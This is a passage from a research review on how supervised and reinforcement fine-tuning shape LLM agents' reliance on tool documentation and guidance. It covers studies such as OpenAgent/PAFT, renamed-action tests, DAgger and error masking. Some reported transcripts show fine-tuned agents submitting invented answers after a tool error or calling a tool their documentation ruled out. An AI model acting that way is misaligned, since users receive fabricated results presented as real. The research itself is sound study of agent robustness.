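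Agents also learn shortcuts, and these don't always make them more obedient. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions available to agents but kept accurate descriptions of each action in the prompt. They tested four models in ALFWorld, a simulated household, before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations that used the original names. Before fine-tuning, the new names changed each model's average score by at most 3.5 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by 14 to 24 points. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46% to 51% with the old names but lowered it from 49.5% to 37% with the new ones. Two of the other three models also scored lower with the new names after fine-tuning than before. In BabyAI, a simpler grid world, the effect of the new names on the fine-tuned models ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of nearly 10.

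These agents had correct documentation but underused it because the old names had always worked. Clean training can therefore also teach an agent to neglect its guide, if the guide never contains anything the agent hasn't already memorised. Such an agent would look robust to a flawed manual but would be no better at judging whether a manual is correct.

### How far learned trust spreads

A model might learn to trust one particular source, or to trust guidance in general. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) describes fine-tuning a model on statements about which famous person an invented name stood for. Each statement carried one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. In a second round of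 training on new statements, the model learned more from those with the reliable string. The difference grew as the link between string and truth became more consistent.

The model could learn this distinction because its data included an unreliable source. Clean training data has no such source, so a model trained on it may extend its trust to many other signals. Jia and Wu's Qwen3 model, trained only on reward marks, also followed misleading quality labels on 80% of questions and misleading star ratings on 91%. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small network for following hints rather than for answering correctly. The network came to follow a weak source more, even in a version of the experiment where that source carried no information. This is evidence that trust can spread after training has strengthened it, but it does not show that accurate hints alone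 would have this effect.

### Habits from pretraining

A language model already has habits when fine-tuning begins. In pretraining, its initial training, it learns from text in which people correct themselves, dispute claims and find mistakes. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by the company Essential AI, tested models partway through pretraining. The researchers gave them worked solutions containing deliberate errors, followed by the word "Wait," and checked whether the models could still reach the right answer. In 231 of 240 combinations of model version and test, the model explicitly corrected at least one error, and success generally rose with the amount of pretraining. One correction is a low bar, and "Wait," is a strong hint that something is wrong, but the results show that the ability exists before any fine-tuning.

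Finished models not advertised as reasoning models can also correct their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning. On one mathematics test, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ, a model trained for long reasoning. One model, for example, noticed that its working used a 50% discount instead of the 30% given in the problem. An agent needs much the same skill to compare a manual with what it sees.

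Fine-tuning may not erase these habits if it is short or regularised (penalised for moving far from the original model). A finite number of clean examples makes doubt less likely, but not impossible. Light training doesn't guarantee that the habits survive, however. Jia and Wu used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Perfect marks produced strong dependence even with very few added parameters and a single pass through the mathematics questions.

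The content of the training examples matters as well as their number. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning on examples that include mistakes and their corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. If such examples strengthen a model's habit of checking, examples that never require checking might weaken that habit, but the experiment did not test this.

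### Rewards for outcomes

SFT and RL affect these habits differently. Suppose an expert takes the High Street and the agent considers a parallel road that would also reach the goal. Under SFT, any probability the agent gives to the parallel road increases the loss. Under RL that rewards only arrival, both routes get the same reward. Similarly, if the demonstrations never include looking at the map before each move, SFT makes the agent less likely to do it, while an outcome reward leaves this habit unchanged unless extra steps reduce the reward.

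Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, measured how fine-tuning affects a model's habit of checking its work. They trained copies of one model on physics problems, either by RL on whether the answer was correct or by SFT on correct solutions from a larger model. They then counted self-correction phrases, such as "Let me recalculate", in 8,000 attempts by each copy. The original model averaged 24.2 of these phrases per attempt, the RL copy 23.9 and the SFT copy 14.4. RL raised the average from 12.9 to 20.6 in successful attempts and lowered it from 31.4 to 27.7 in failed ones, while SFT lowered it in both. Some of the reduction under SFT may come from copying the larger model's style. None of the problems came with flawed guidance, so the study did not test resistance to bad advice.

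But outcome rewards don't remove the basic problem. In the two-action model with a perfect guide, an agent that departs from the guide always fails, so RL discourages doubt just as SFT does. Shah and colleagues describe a case of extreme obedience under RL. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it earned rewards only for its own correct visits, never for following. When the researchers swapped in a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could see its own penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it could even repeat a wrong route after the partner had left.

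That agent was not a language model and had no pretrained knowledge that partners can be wrong. It was also trained to predict its partner's position, which may have made it pay more attention to the partner. Still, penalties at test time did not help the agent, which had never learned to treat them as a reason to stop following its partner.

### Predictions that experiments can check

If perfect guidance itself causes fragility, a model trained on it should follow bad advice more often than a copy trained on the same tasks with some flawed guides but still with correct target answers. The difference should grow as the training guides become more reliable, and grow fastest around the point where their reliability passes the model's own.

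Fine-tuning on perfect guidance should do larger and more consistent damage when an agent can detect flaws in its instructions only by its own judgement. Results should vary more between models for flaws that the environment reveals, such as through an error message, because the response depends on what each model learned in pretraining. An experiment that tests only flaws that trigger error messages could therefore miss most of the effect.

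Longer training on clean demonstrations should do more harm than a short run, unless the demonstrations show the agent checking its guidance. RL should do less harm than SFT when a task can be solved in several ways, but it should have little advantage when departing from the guidance always fails.

If this argument is right, fine-tuning on perfect guidance should make a model's score drop more when the guidance is flawed. It is less certain that the model will score lower under flawed guidance than it would have without fine-tuning, because the skill it gains can outweigh the harm from added obedience. A lower score is most likely when the model could already do the task well and had little left to learn except to trust the guide.

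## Supervised fine-tuning on clean tool-use demonstrations

In most tests so far, fine-tuning on clean demonstrations has raised an agent's score on tasks with flaws, but has raised its score on tasks without flaws by more. The most detailed evidence comes from Lv and colleagues, who trained a model on tool-use tasks in which every tool worked as documented, then tested it with misleading tool names, broken tools and changed rules. For comparison, they also trained a copy on data that included such problems.

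### The OpenAgent experiment

In the OpenAgent experiment, the agent answers questions about places in Beijing using 12 software tools. One tool looks up a place's coordinates from its name, another its telephone number from its coordinates, and a third its name from its telephone number. Other tools give districts, categories, distances and ticket prices. No tool looks up coordinates directly from a telephone number, so an agent that starts with a number has to find the name first. Tasks take one to six steps. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with random ones so the model could not answer from memory, and used different places for training and testing.

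The experiment used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 6,050 training examples and 880 test tasks. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for 800 steps on demonstrations in which every tool call succeeded. A second copy was trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for 280 steps, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the correct format. Under unmodified test conditions, the untrained model solved 29.3% of the tasks, the SFT copy 82.3% and the RL copy 91.4%.

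The RL training was not quite as clean as the SFT training, which included no failures. When the RL copy made a bad call during training, the environment returned a basic error code, so the copy was exposed to its own failures.

Five of the changes at test time matter most here:

- **A familiar name with a new meaning.** The tool for adult ticket prices keeps its name, but its description now limits it to service fees. A new tool with a different name gives the ticket price.
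- **An error.** A tool returns a message that it is unavailable, although the agent could get the answer with another tool.
- **An empty result.** A tool returns nothing, without any warning.
- **A tool redirection.** The error message names a tool to use instead.
- **A value redirection.** The error message gives a new value for a setting, such as "Requires mode=3" after the agent has sent mode 2.

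The agent receives a goal and a list of tools with descriptions but no plan, so none of these changes tests its response to a flawed plan. In the first test, the new description is true and only the old name is misleading. An agent that believed every description in its prompt would pass, so an agent that fails is paying too little attention to correct documentation. The other four tests are closer to misaligned guidance, because the agent's list of tools no longer matches how the tools behave.

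### A familiar name with a new meaning

The main results for this test cover only the ticket-price tool and give losses as proportions. The table adds the underlying scores from the appendix.

| Model | Unchanged tools | Misleading name | Loss in points | Proportional loss | Calls to the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 20.6% | 8.8 | 29.8% | 1.6% |
| SFT, 200 steps | 65.6% | 21.1% | 44.4 | 67.7% | 37.9% |
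| SFT, 400 steps | 80.8% | 37.3% | 43.5 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| SFT, 600 steps | 81.6% | 39.8% | 41.8 | 51.3% | 23.8% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.3% | 40.8% | 41.5 | 50.4% | 23.4% |
| RL, 280 steps | 91.4% | 64.3% | 27.0 | 29.6% | 4.8% |

Clean SFT roughly doubled the score with the misleading name, from 20.6% to 40.8%. But it also made the loss caused by that name almost five times as large in points and raised the proportional loss from 29.8% to 50.4%. RL tripled the loss in points but did not change the proportional loss.

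The last column, which appears to be a percentage of tool calls, is the most direct evidence that SFT changed the model's behaviour. The untrained model rarely called the tool whose description ruled it out, but the SFT model often did. In one transcript, the distance tool's altered description said that it was for testing only and returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. A trained model repeated this in its reasoning, called the tool anyway and submitted the result as its answer.

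The effect varied between tools, and the main results are for the tool where it was largest. When the researchers changed the distance tool instead, the proportional loss rose from 22% to 37% over the 800 steps of SFT. With the coordinate-lookup tool, it fell slightly, from 35% to 31%. The loss in points grew for all three tools.

### Errors, empty results and redirections

The next table averages the appendix results over the same three tools. The figures in brackets are proportional losses.

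| Change at test time | Untrained | SFT, 800 steps | RL, 280 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Familiar name, new meaning | 20.8% (29%) | 49.8% (39%) | 68.7% (25%) |
| Error | 22.2% (24%) | 55.3% (33%) | 67.7% (26%) |
| Empty result | 19.8% (33%) | 55.2% (33%) | 62.5% (32%) |
| Tool redirection | 23.1% (21%) | 57.3% (30%) | 89.1% (2%) |
| Value redirection | 29.5% (none) | 57.6% (30%) | 83.7% (8%) |

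SFT more than doubled the score on four of these five tests and nearly doubled it on the fifth. But the fine-tuned model lost many more points than the untrained model on all five.

Value redirection is the clearest case of harm. The untrained model lost none of its successes when it received a message to change a setting, while the SFT model lost 30%. In one transcript, the SFT model interpreted the message about mode 3 as making one of the two places the "main point" and looked up an irrelevant telephone number. The RL model repeated the call with mode 3.

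Lv and colleagues also measured how readily the agents changed course after a failed call. Their exploration score is

e<sup>−(*n* − 1)</sup>,

where *n* is the number of invalid attempts with the old call. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and one that needs two failures scores about 0.37. After a plain error, the untrained model averaged between 0.33 and 0.80, depending on the tool, and the SFT model between 0.01 and 0.21. With value redirection, the untrained model averaged at least 0.65 and the SFT model at most 0.04.

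These near-zero scores probably come from the researchers giving a zero when the agent never switched. Long runs of repeated calls are a less likely cause, since the SFT model made only about three calls per task. Zeros for never switching would also fit a transcript in which the distance tool returned an error and the SFT model replied that it had calculated the distance, then gave an invented number.

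The RL-trained agent adapted almost perfectly when a message named the replacement tool, but after an error that didn't name one, it explored less than the untrained model on two of the three tools. When a tool returned nothing, all three models succeeded about a third less often.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the prediction that clean training does most harm when an agent has to rely on its own judgement. The proportional loss grew most when the message gave an explicit remedy, and not at all when the agent had to notice an empty result for itself. The untrained model may have been so poor at noticing empty results that it had little ability to lose. An empty result also differs from a doubtful instruction, because the agent can see that it has no answer without overruling anyone's advice.

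### Where training helped and where it lowered the score

In two tests by Lv and colleagues, clean SFT made the model much less sensitive to awkward requests, and it helped more than RL did. When they buried the question in irrelevant text, the untrained model kept 48% of its original score, the RL model 67% and the SFT model 91%. With vague or roundabout wording, the figures were 71%, 82% and 95%. Learning the tasks evidently helped the model pick out what the user wanted.

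In another test, the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on one another and described the new order correctly. The untrained model solved 20.2% of these tasks. After 200, 400 and 600 steps of SFT, the model solved 16.9%, 13.4% and 15.1%, even though it now solved far more of the ordinary tasks. This is the only accuracy test in the study where clean training lowered the score below the untrained model's. Lv and colleagues do not explain why the score then rose to 39.7% by step 800, while the score on ordinary tasks barely changed.

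The SFT model could also mention a change without acting on it. One task required calculating a ticket's original price from its discounted price, using a new discount factor given in the description. The model wrote that the factor was now 0.1 and that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94, then submitted "94.0 (188)" as its answer.

The SFT model also almost stopped declining impossible tasks. In one test, where a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the untrained model correctly declined 12.2% of the time and the SFT model 0.2%. Every training example had ended in an answer, so none showed a model declining a task. The RL model also often invented an answer, although it was more likely to acknowledge the failure first.

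### Why RL adapted better

Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT made the agent carry out its actions in sequence without using the results. In the demonstrations, each result confirmed that the last action had worked, so the model could often predict the next action without using that result. Under RL, ignoring an error usually led to a wrong answer and a lower reward.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of seeing error codes, which only the RL copy had seen. An RL agent that had never made a failed call might adapt less well, and an SFT agent that had seen error codes might adapt better.

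RL agents can also become dependent on the tools they trained with. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with a one-line description of each tool. At test time, they renamed the 13 tools and merged them into five, with updated descriptions. With these new tools, the model solved 2.7% of the tasks, down from 13.5% before RL. RL also widened the gap between scores with the original and new tools.

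A different RL algorithm did much better when the training prompts contained more useful information. These prompts described when each tool would work, how it related to the others, which tools the agent could currently use, and what it was carrying. The agent's score fell from 86.9% to 69.6% with the new tools, a loss of about 17 points, compared with 48 points for an agent trained with the one-line descriptions. The agents trained with less information often called tools that did not exist, such as `GoToLocation`.

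Kim and colleagues gave each agent the same kind of information during testing as during training, so some of the advantage may come from better prompts at test time. But agents given a list of the currently available tools, without the fuller descriptions, still lost 45 points. This suggests agents learn to read documentation when it helps them during training.

### Adding flaws to the demonstrations

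Lv and colleagues' main remedy is Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). It uses the same model and SFT procedure but alters a share of the demonstrations:

*D*<sub>PAFT</sub> = (1 − α) *D*<sub>clean</sub> ∪ α · *G*(*D*<sub>clean</sub>),

where *D*<sub>clean</sub> is the original data, *G* stands for the alterations, and α is 0.3 by default. So about 70% of the training data stays clean.

There are three kinds of alteration. The first inserts unexpected feedback, such as a notice that a tool has moved, and shows the agent making a corrected call. The second inserts an unfixable error and ends with a refusal. The third rewrites the names and descriptions of tools without changing their function.

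The table gives the results after 800 steps. Losses are proportional, so lower is better for the first three measures.

| Training data | Loss: misleading name | Loss: tool redirection | Loss: new subject area | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 50.4% | 45.3% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| All three alterations | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 99.6% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1% | 3.2% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
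| Unfixable errors only | 38.9% | 36.5% | 31.7% | 99.2% |
| Rewritten tools only | 14.9% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 2.1% |

Each alteration mostly protected against its own kind of problem. Practice with unexpected feedback nearly eliminated the loss from redirections but did little for refusals. Practice with unfixable errors raised the refusal rate to 99.2%, but most of the other losses remained. All three alterations reduced the loss from misleading names, but none protected the model against everything. Altering 20% or 40% of the data gave somewhat worse results than altering 30%, though still far better than training on clean data.

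Two columns of this table don't match the appendix. For tool redirection, the appendix gives SFT losses of 21% to 41%, depending on the tool, rather than 45.3%. Lv and colleagues label the third column as the test with reversed dependencies, but the numbers for clean SFT match a different test, in which medical registration replaces the questions about places. The heading here therefore names the medical registration test.

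The main comparison is still strong evidence that the content of the demonstrations matters. Both models had the same number of SFT steps, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain a loss of 50.4% in one and 4.1% in the other. But the altered data contained examples of both the flaw and the right response, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained from training on flaws without demonstrations of recovery.

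It is also unclear whether the protection made the model worse at other tasks, because Lv and colleagues do not report how well the PAFT model did on unaltered tasks or how often it refused tasks it could have solved. A model that refused far too readily could also score 99.6% on a test containing only impossible tasks. The small losses on the solvable tests make extreme over-refusal unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder version.

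These results all come from one fairly small model and a narrow set of synthetic tasks. As a check, the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service, gathered new training data and retrained the SFT and RL models. The same broad pattern appeared, so the artificial tool is less likely to have caused it. But they used the same model and the same kinds of flaw, and they still didn't give the agent a plan that could be wrong.

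### A comparison on a smaller model

A second study, *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found that clean SFT can greatly lower an agent's score when tools fail. It compared versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 199 tool-use tasks and altered copies of them. In one group of altered tasks, the agent's first tool call returned a temporary error, such as a timeout, and the agent had to try again correctly. In another, misleading names or descriptions made the wrong tool look cheaper or faster than the right one.

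The scores under flaws below are the clean score minus the reported loss.

| Version | Unaltered tasks | After a tool error | Misleading tool information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| SFT on clean data | 59.8% | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| RL on clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% | 18.8% |
| RL on altered data | 64.3% | 41.2% | 31.2% |

Clean SFT left the score on unaltered tasks almost unchanged but cut the score after a tool error from about 37% to 2%. The gap between the two scores therefore widened because of the drop after errors, not from improvement on unaltered tasks. If the clean demonstrations never continued past an error, the model saw no second attempts and may have learned to stop after the first.

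When the tool information was misleading, by contrast, the untrained model already lost about 45 points, and neither clean SFT nor clean RL changed that loss by more than half a point. So whether clean training made this model more fragile depended on the type of flaw. This test is closer to flawed guidance than the tool-error test is, because the mistake is in the information the agent receives beforehand. But the untrained model's score was already low, so training had limited room to lower it further.

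The altered data in the last row included misleading tool information but no tool errors. Even so, after training on this data, tool errors lowered performance by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 points after clean RL. Zhou and colleagues found that the model gave up less often, and they suggest that it had learned to persist. However, errors lowered the untrained model's performance by 23.7 points, so the altered data mainly prevented the extra fragility that came with clean RL.

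Training on other alterations, such as typing errors and duplicate tools, gave less protection against misleading tool information. It raised the score on tasks with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%, whereas a training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. As with PAFT, the model improved most when its training included the flaw it was tested on.

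### Tool meanings or memorised names

Gu and colleagues' experiment with renamed actions showed agents neglecting accurate documentation. They ran the same kind of test in 16 environments. Their method, PIPE, replaces action names with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", or with meaningless codes such as "z1". A program rejects the old names and translates the new ones back before they reach the environment, so the task doesn't change.

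Some agents failed almost completely. AgentLM-14b, which its developers had fine-tuned on demonstrations from several of these environments, scored 61.2 in the WebShop online store with the original names, but only 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with codes. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names and slightly higher with both kinds of new name. Gu and colleagues did not test AgentLM's base model, so they could not measure how much of its weakness came from the fine-tuning.

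The models they fine-tuned themselves allow a before-and-after comparison. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60 to 86 with the original names and from 53 to 63 with the new ones (averaged over synonyms and codes), so the gap grew from 7 points to 23. In WebShop, training raised the same model's score from 11 to 86 with the original names and from 14 to 83 with the new ones, so most of the improvement carried over.

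Fine-tuned agents sometimes kept using the old action names after synonyms had replaced them. In SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma3-4B model used an old name about 13 times per task, compared with 0.15 times before fine-tuning. In a WebShop transcript, an agent tried to click on a product option, received the message "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead", and tried to click again. The OpenAgent model similarly failed to follow redirections.

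To measure the preference directly, Gu and colleagues made both names valid at once. They counted how often an agent used each name in a task and calculated

(*n*<sub>old</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>new</sub> + 1),

then took the geometric mean over tasks, which limits the influence of extreme cases. A value of 1 means no preference. Training raised Gemma3-4B's value in SciWorld from 0.88 to 7.69. In WebShop, though, the AgentLM models had values close to 1, despite their collapse when the old names stopped working. A preference for familiar names therefore can't explain every failure.

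Gu and colleagues think that agents are more likely to memorise names when they have to learn many tools from little data. The results from SciWorld, which has 26 action names, fit this explanation. So do those from a database environment with only one, where renaming made little difference. AgentLM's results in WebShop do not fit, because that environment has only two actions. The way the demonstrations present the tools may matter as much as their number.

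### Longer training

Fragility mostly peaks early in Lv and colleagues' SFT results, although they conclude that robustness declines as training continues. With the misleading ticket-price name, the proportional loss was 67.7% at step 200 and fell at every later checkpoint. With the distance tool, the loss grew after step 200 but hardly changed after step 400.

The peak may be partly an oddity of the 200-step checkpoint. That checkpoint solved 65.6% of ordinary tasks but 84.7% of tasks with irrelevant text around the question. It made 2.2 calls per ordinary task, compared with 2.9 by the end of training, so it may often have answered before it finished looking things up.

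Gu and colleagues also found no single pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data. The gap between old and new names widened early and later narrowed in a database environment, but it persisted throughout in SciWorld. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) offers only weak evidence of harm from more data. It reports that doubling the number of SFT examples lowered a Llama model's score on RoTBench, a test with altered tool names, from 61.0% to 59.1%.

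These results do not support the prediction that a long run of clean SFT always does more harm than a short one. A model may first learn which names and sequences succeed, and only later learn what the tools do. In OpenAgent, the steadier decline came from RL. With misleading names, the RL model kept 82% to 93% of its original score after 40 steps, depending on the tool, and 70% to 80% after 280. Its score with misleading names still rose over that period because it learned the tasks faster than it became fragile.

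## Recovering after a mistake

An agent that follows a bad instruction can end up in a situation that no perfect demonstration contains. If it follows its manual to the wrong page of a website, it has to continue from there, but its training data only shows experts working from the right page. So training only on perfect demonstrations could make an agent fragile even if it doesn't teach the agent to trust its manual too much. In several experiments, agents recovered better after training on mistakes followed by corrections. Those experiments covered the agents' own mistakes and broken tools, but not bad instructions.

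### How errors compound

SFT on demonstrations is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the damage from imperfect copying can grow with the square of the task's length. A simplified version of the argument assumes a task of *T* steps, an expert who makes no mistakes, and a learner that chooses wrongly with probability ε in any situation the expert would reach.

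1. Until its first mistake, the learner stays in situations the expert would reach. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the learner may be in a situation its training never covered. In the worst case, it gets all the remaining steps wrong, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 wrong steps including the first.
3. Adding up the possibilities for every step gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most

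ε[*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell proved that the damage is at most *T*²ε. Doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the damage, because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake and more steps after it that can go wrong.

The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for two invented agents that both have an ε of 1%. One never recovers from a mistake, while the other recovers after three wrong steps.

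| Task length | Never recovers | Recovers after three wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 steps | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 40 steps | 7.2 | 1.2 |

Both agents make at least one mistake in about a third of the 40-step tasks. The first agent fails all of those tasks, but the second may still complete many of them.

Now suppose both agents obey a manual with one false instruction, at a random point in a 40-step task. The manual is certain to take them off the expert's path, rather than 1% likely to. The agent that never recovers gets about 20 steps wrong on average, however well it copied the expert in training. More clean demonstrations could reduce ε, but they wouldn't reduce this loss unless they also taught the agent to recover.

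Foster, Block and Misra (2024) qualified the theory in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proving that the damage from plain imitation can grow no faster than in proportion to the task's length. Their proof uses the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss in SFT, and requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. The guarantee also assumes that the learner faces the same environment as the expert, so it doesn't cover an agent misled by a false manual.

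### Demonstrating recovery

One remedy is to show the learner what the expert would do in the situations the learner's own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It first trains a learner on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the existing data, retrains the learner on all of it and repeats the process.

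The expected damage is then at most about *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches. The factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total damage if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the damage grows linearly with *T*. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left in the task, and DAgger may have no advantage.

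DAgger has to run a half-trained learner, which can be dangerous with a physical robot. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration, so the robot veers off course and the expert has to steer it back. The learner trains on the expert's intended actions, which include these corrections.

The noise should resemble the mistakes the learner will make. DART therefore trains a preliminary learner and compares its action *â<sub>t</sub>* with the expert's action *a<sub>t</sub>*\* at each step. It sets the noise covariance, which describes the size and direction of the disturbances, to the average of

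(*â<sub>t</sub>* − *a<sub>t</sub>*\*)(*â<sub>t</sub>* − *a<sub>t</sub>*\*)<sup>T</sup>,

then rescales it to match the error expected from the final learner.

In a simulation of a walking humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during training, whereas DAgger ran learners that earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance by 62% on average over plain imitation. Laskey and colleagues prove that noise tightens a limit on the mismatch between training and use, a weaker result than DAgger's linear guarantee. They also show that noise does not help if the learner can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

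*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. A larger language model served as the expert, or teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher's share of turns shrank as training went on. The teacher supplied the target action at every turn, even when the student acted.

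On 466 tasks from the test set SWE-bench Verified, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 11.2% before training, 22.9% after SFT on the teacher's successful attempts, and 27.3% after DAgger. A student with 8 billion parameters solved 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively.

Li and colleagues also let the smaller students work alone and measured how far their predictions diverged from the teacher's in the situations they reached. During SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial fall. Beyond a point, then, longer training on the teacher's attempts made the student match the teacher less closely in situations the student reached itself. This reduced success only slightly. On a subset of 100 tasks, the SFT student's score peaked at 20% and ended at 19%, while the DAgger student reached 26%.

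*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that a language-model teacher can be wrong, and that an agent's action may prove right or wrong only several steps later. DAgger nevertheless treats every label as correct as soon as the teacher supplies it.

### Learning the correction without the error

A demonstration of recovery has to contain a mistake, and imitating the whole demonstration would teach the mistake too. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai et al., 2025) gives an example from the WebShop online store. An agent looking for a black wall lamp opened the page of a table lamp, noticed the error and clicked "back to search". Of those two clicks, only the second is worth copying.

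Developers usually solve this by masking the loss on the wrong action. For a demonstration with actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>T</sub>*, the loss becomes

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *m<sub>t</sub>* log π(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *h<sub>t</sub>*),

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything that came before action *t*, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is 0 for a wrong action and 1 for any other. The wrong click stays in the history, so the model learns what to do after it, but training doesn't make that click more likely.

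Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, measured how much masking matters. They had GPT-4o invent text-based environments and act as both the player and the game master, who described the result of each action and pointed out errors. Each demonstration had to contain at least two mistakes that the player later corrected. They then trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 8,000 examples and tested them on household tasks in ALFWorld and 282 tasks in four other environments. None of the test environments had appeared in training.

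| Training data | ALFWorld | Other four environments, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and corrections, with errors masked | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| The same, with corrections masked too | 40.3% | 19.5% |
| No errors or corrections | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Errors and corrections, nothing masked | 29.9% | 12.4% |

Imitating the errors clearly lowered the ALFWorld score, by almost 19 points. Fu, He and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study of school mathematics problems, so how much masking matters may depend on the task. The benefit of including corrections is less certain. Compared with error-free data, corrections made no real difference in ALFWorld and added about 6 points (roughly 16 tasks) elsewhere.

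Masking also requires a way to identify the errors. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains software agents, searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the actions that caused them. It exempts errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, since these are normal in debugging. Masking raised the agents' performance by more than 2 points. But this method can't catch a mistake that produces no error message, such as editing the wrong file.

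### New wording for correct instructions

Fu, He and colleagues also report that AgentRefine is more robust to changes in its environment, but their comparison suggests that the corrections aren't the reason. They made four small changes to ALFWorld's instructions, such as replacing "go to" with "move to", and adjusted the environment to match. The new instructions were all correct, so the test is closer to Gu and colleagues' experiments with renamed actions than to a test with a flawed manual.

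Of two agents trained on ordinary demonstrations, AgentGym fell from 61.9% to an average of about 37%, and Agent-FLAN fell from 67.2% to an average of about 38%. AgentRefine rose from 44.8% to about 50%. However, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN were trained on ALFWorld and could have memorised its wording, whereas AgentRefine was not.

A fairer comparison is between the versions trained on 8,000 examples. With the changed instructions, the version trained on corrections averaged 48.5% and the version trained without them averaged 48.7%. Halving the training data lowered the average to about 30%. The number and variety of examples therefore seem to explain robustness to new wording better than the corrections do.

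### Useful actions in failed attempts

Developers often discard demonstrations that end in failure, although these may contain good decisions and attempts at recovery. Lan and colleagues looked for the useful parts by having a student model take over from GPT-4 at several points in each failed attempt. If the student succeeded from one point but failed from the next, they inferred that GPT-4 had made a harmful move in between. When they later found a successful continuation from the second point, they trained the student on that continuation and masked everything before it.

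The student could sometimes complete a task from the start but not from the situation left by the expert's mistake. In those cases, the student had the skill to do the task but couldn't use it in an unfamiliar situation. The theory of compounding errors predicts this weakness.

| Training method | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All of the expert's attempts | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful attempts only | 46.4% | 61.0% |
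| Successful attempts, then the student's own successes | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, plus useful parts of failed attempts | 58.4% | 68.5% |

Lan and colleagues found that training the student to copy whole failed attempts worked worse than leaving those attempts out, but training it on selected parts of them helped. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of learning to recover, because the selected parts also gave the student solutions to harder tasks. They tested the agents only on ordinary tasks, so the gains are in general ability and don't measure how much flawed instructions hurt performance.

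### Broken tools

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to recover when a tool fails. It inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed results into demonstrations from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks. GPT-5 then wrote a recovery from each failure, producing more than 50,000 examples. The training loss gives extra weight to the recovery steps. During use, the agent also compares each failure with at least 55 stored cases and applies the remedy from the closest match.

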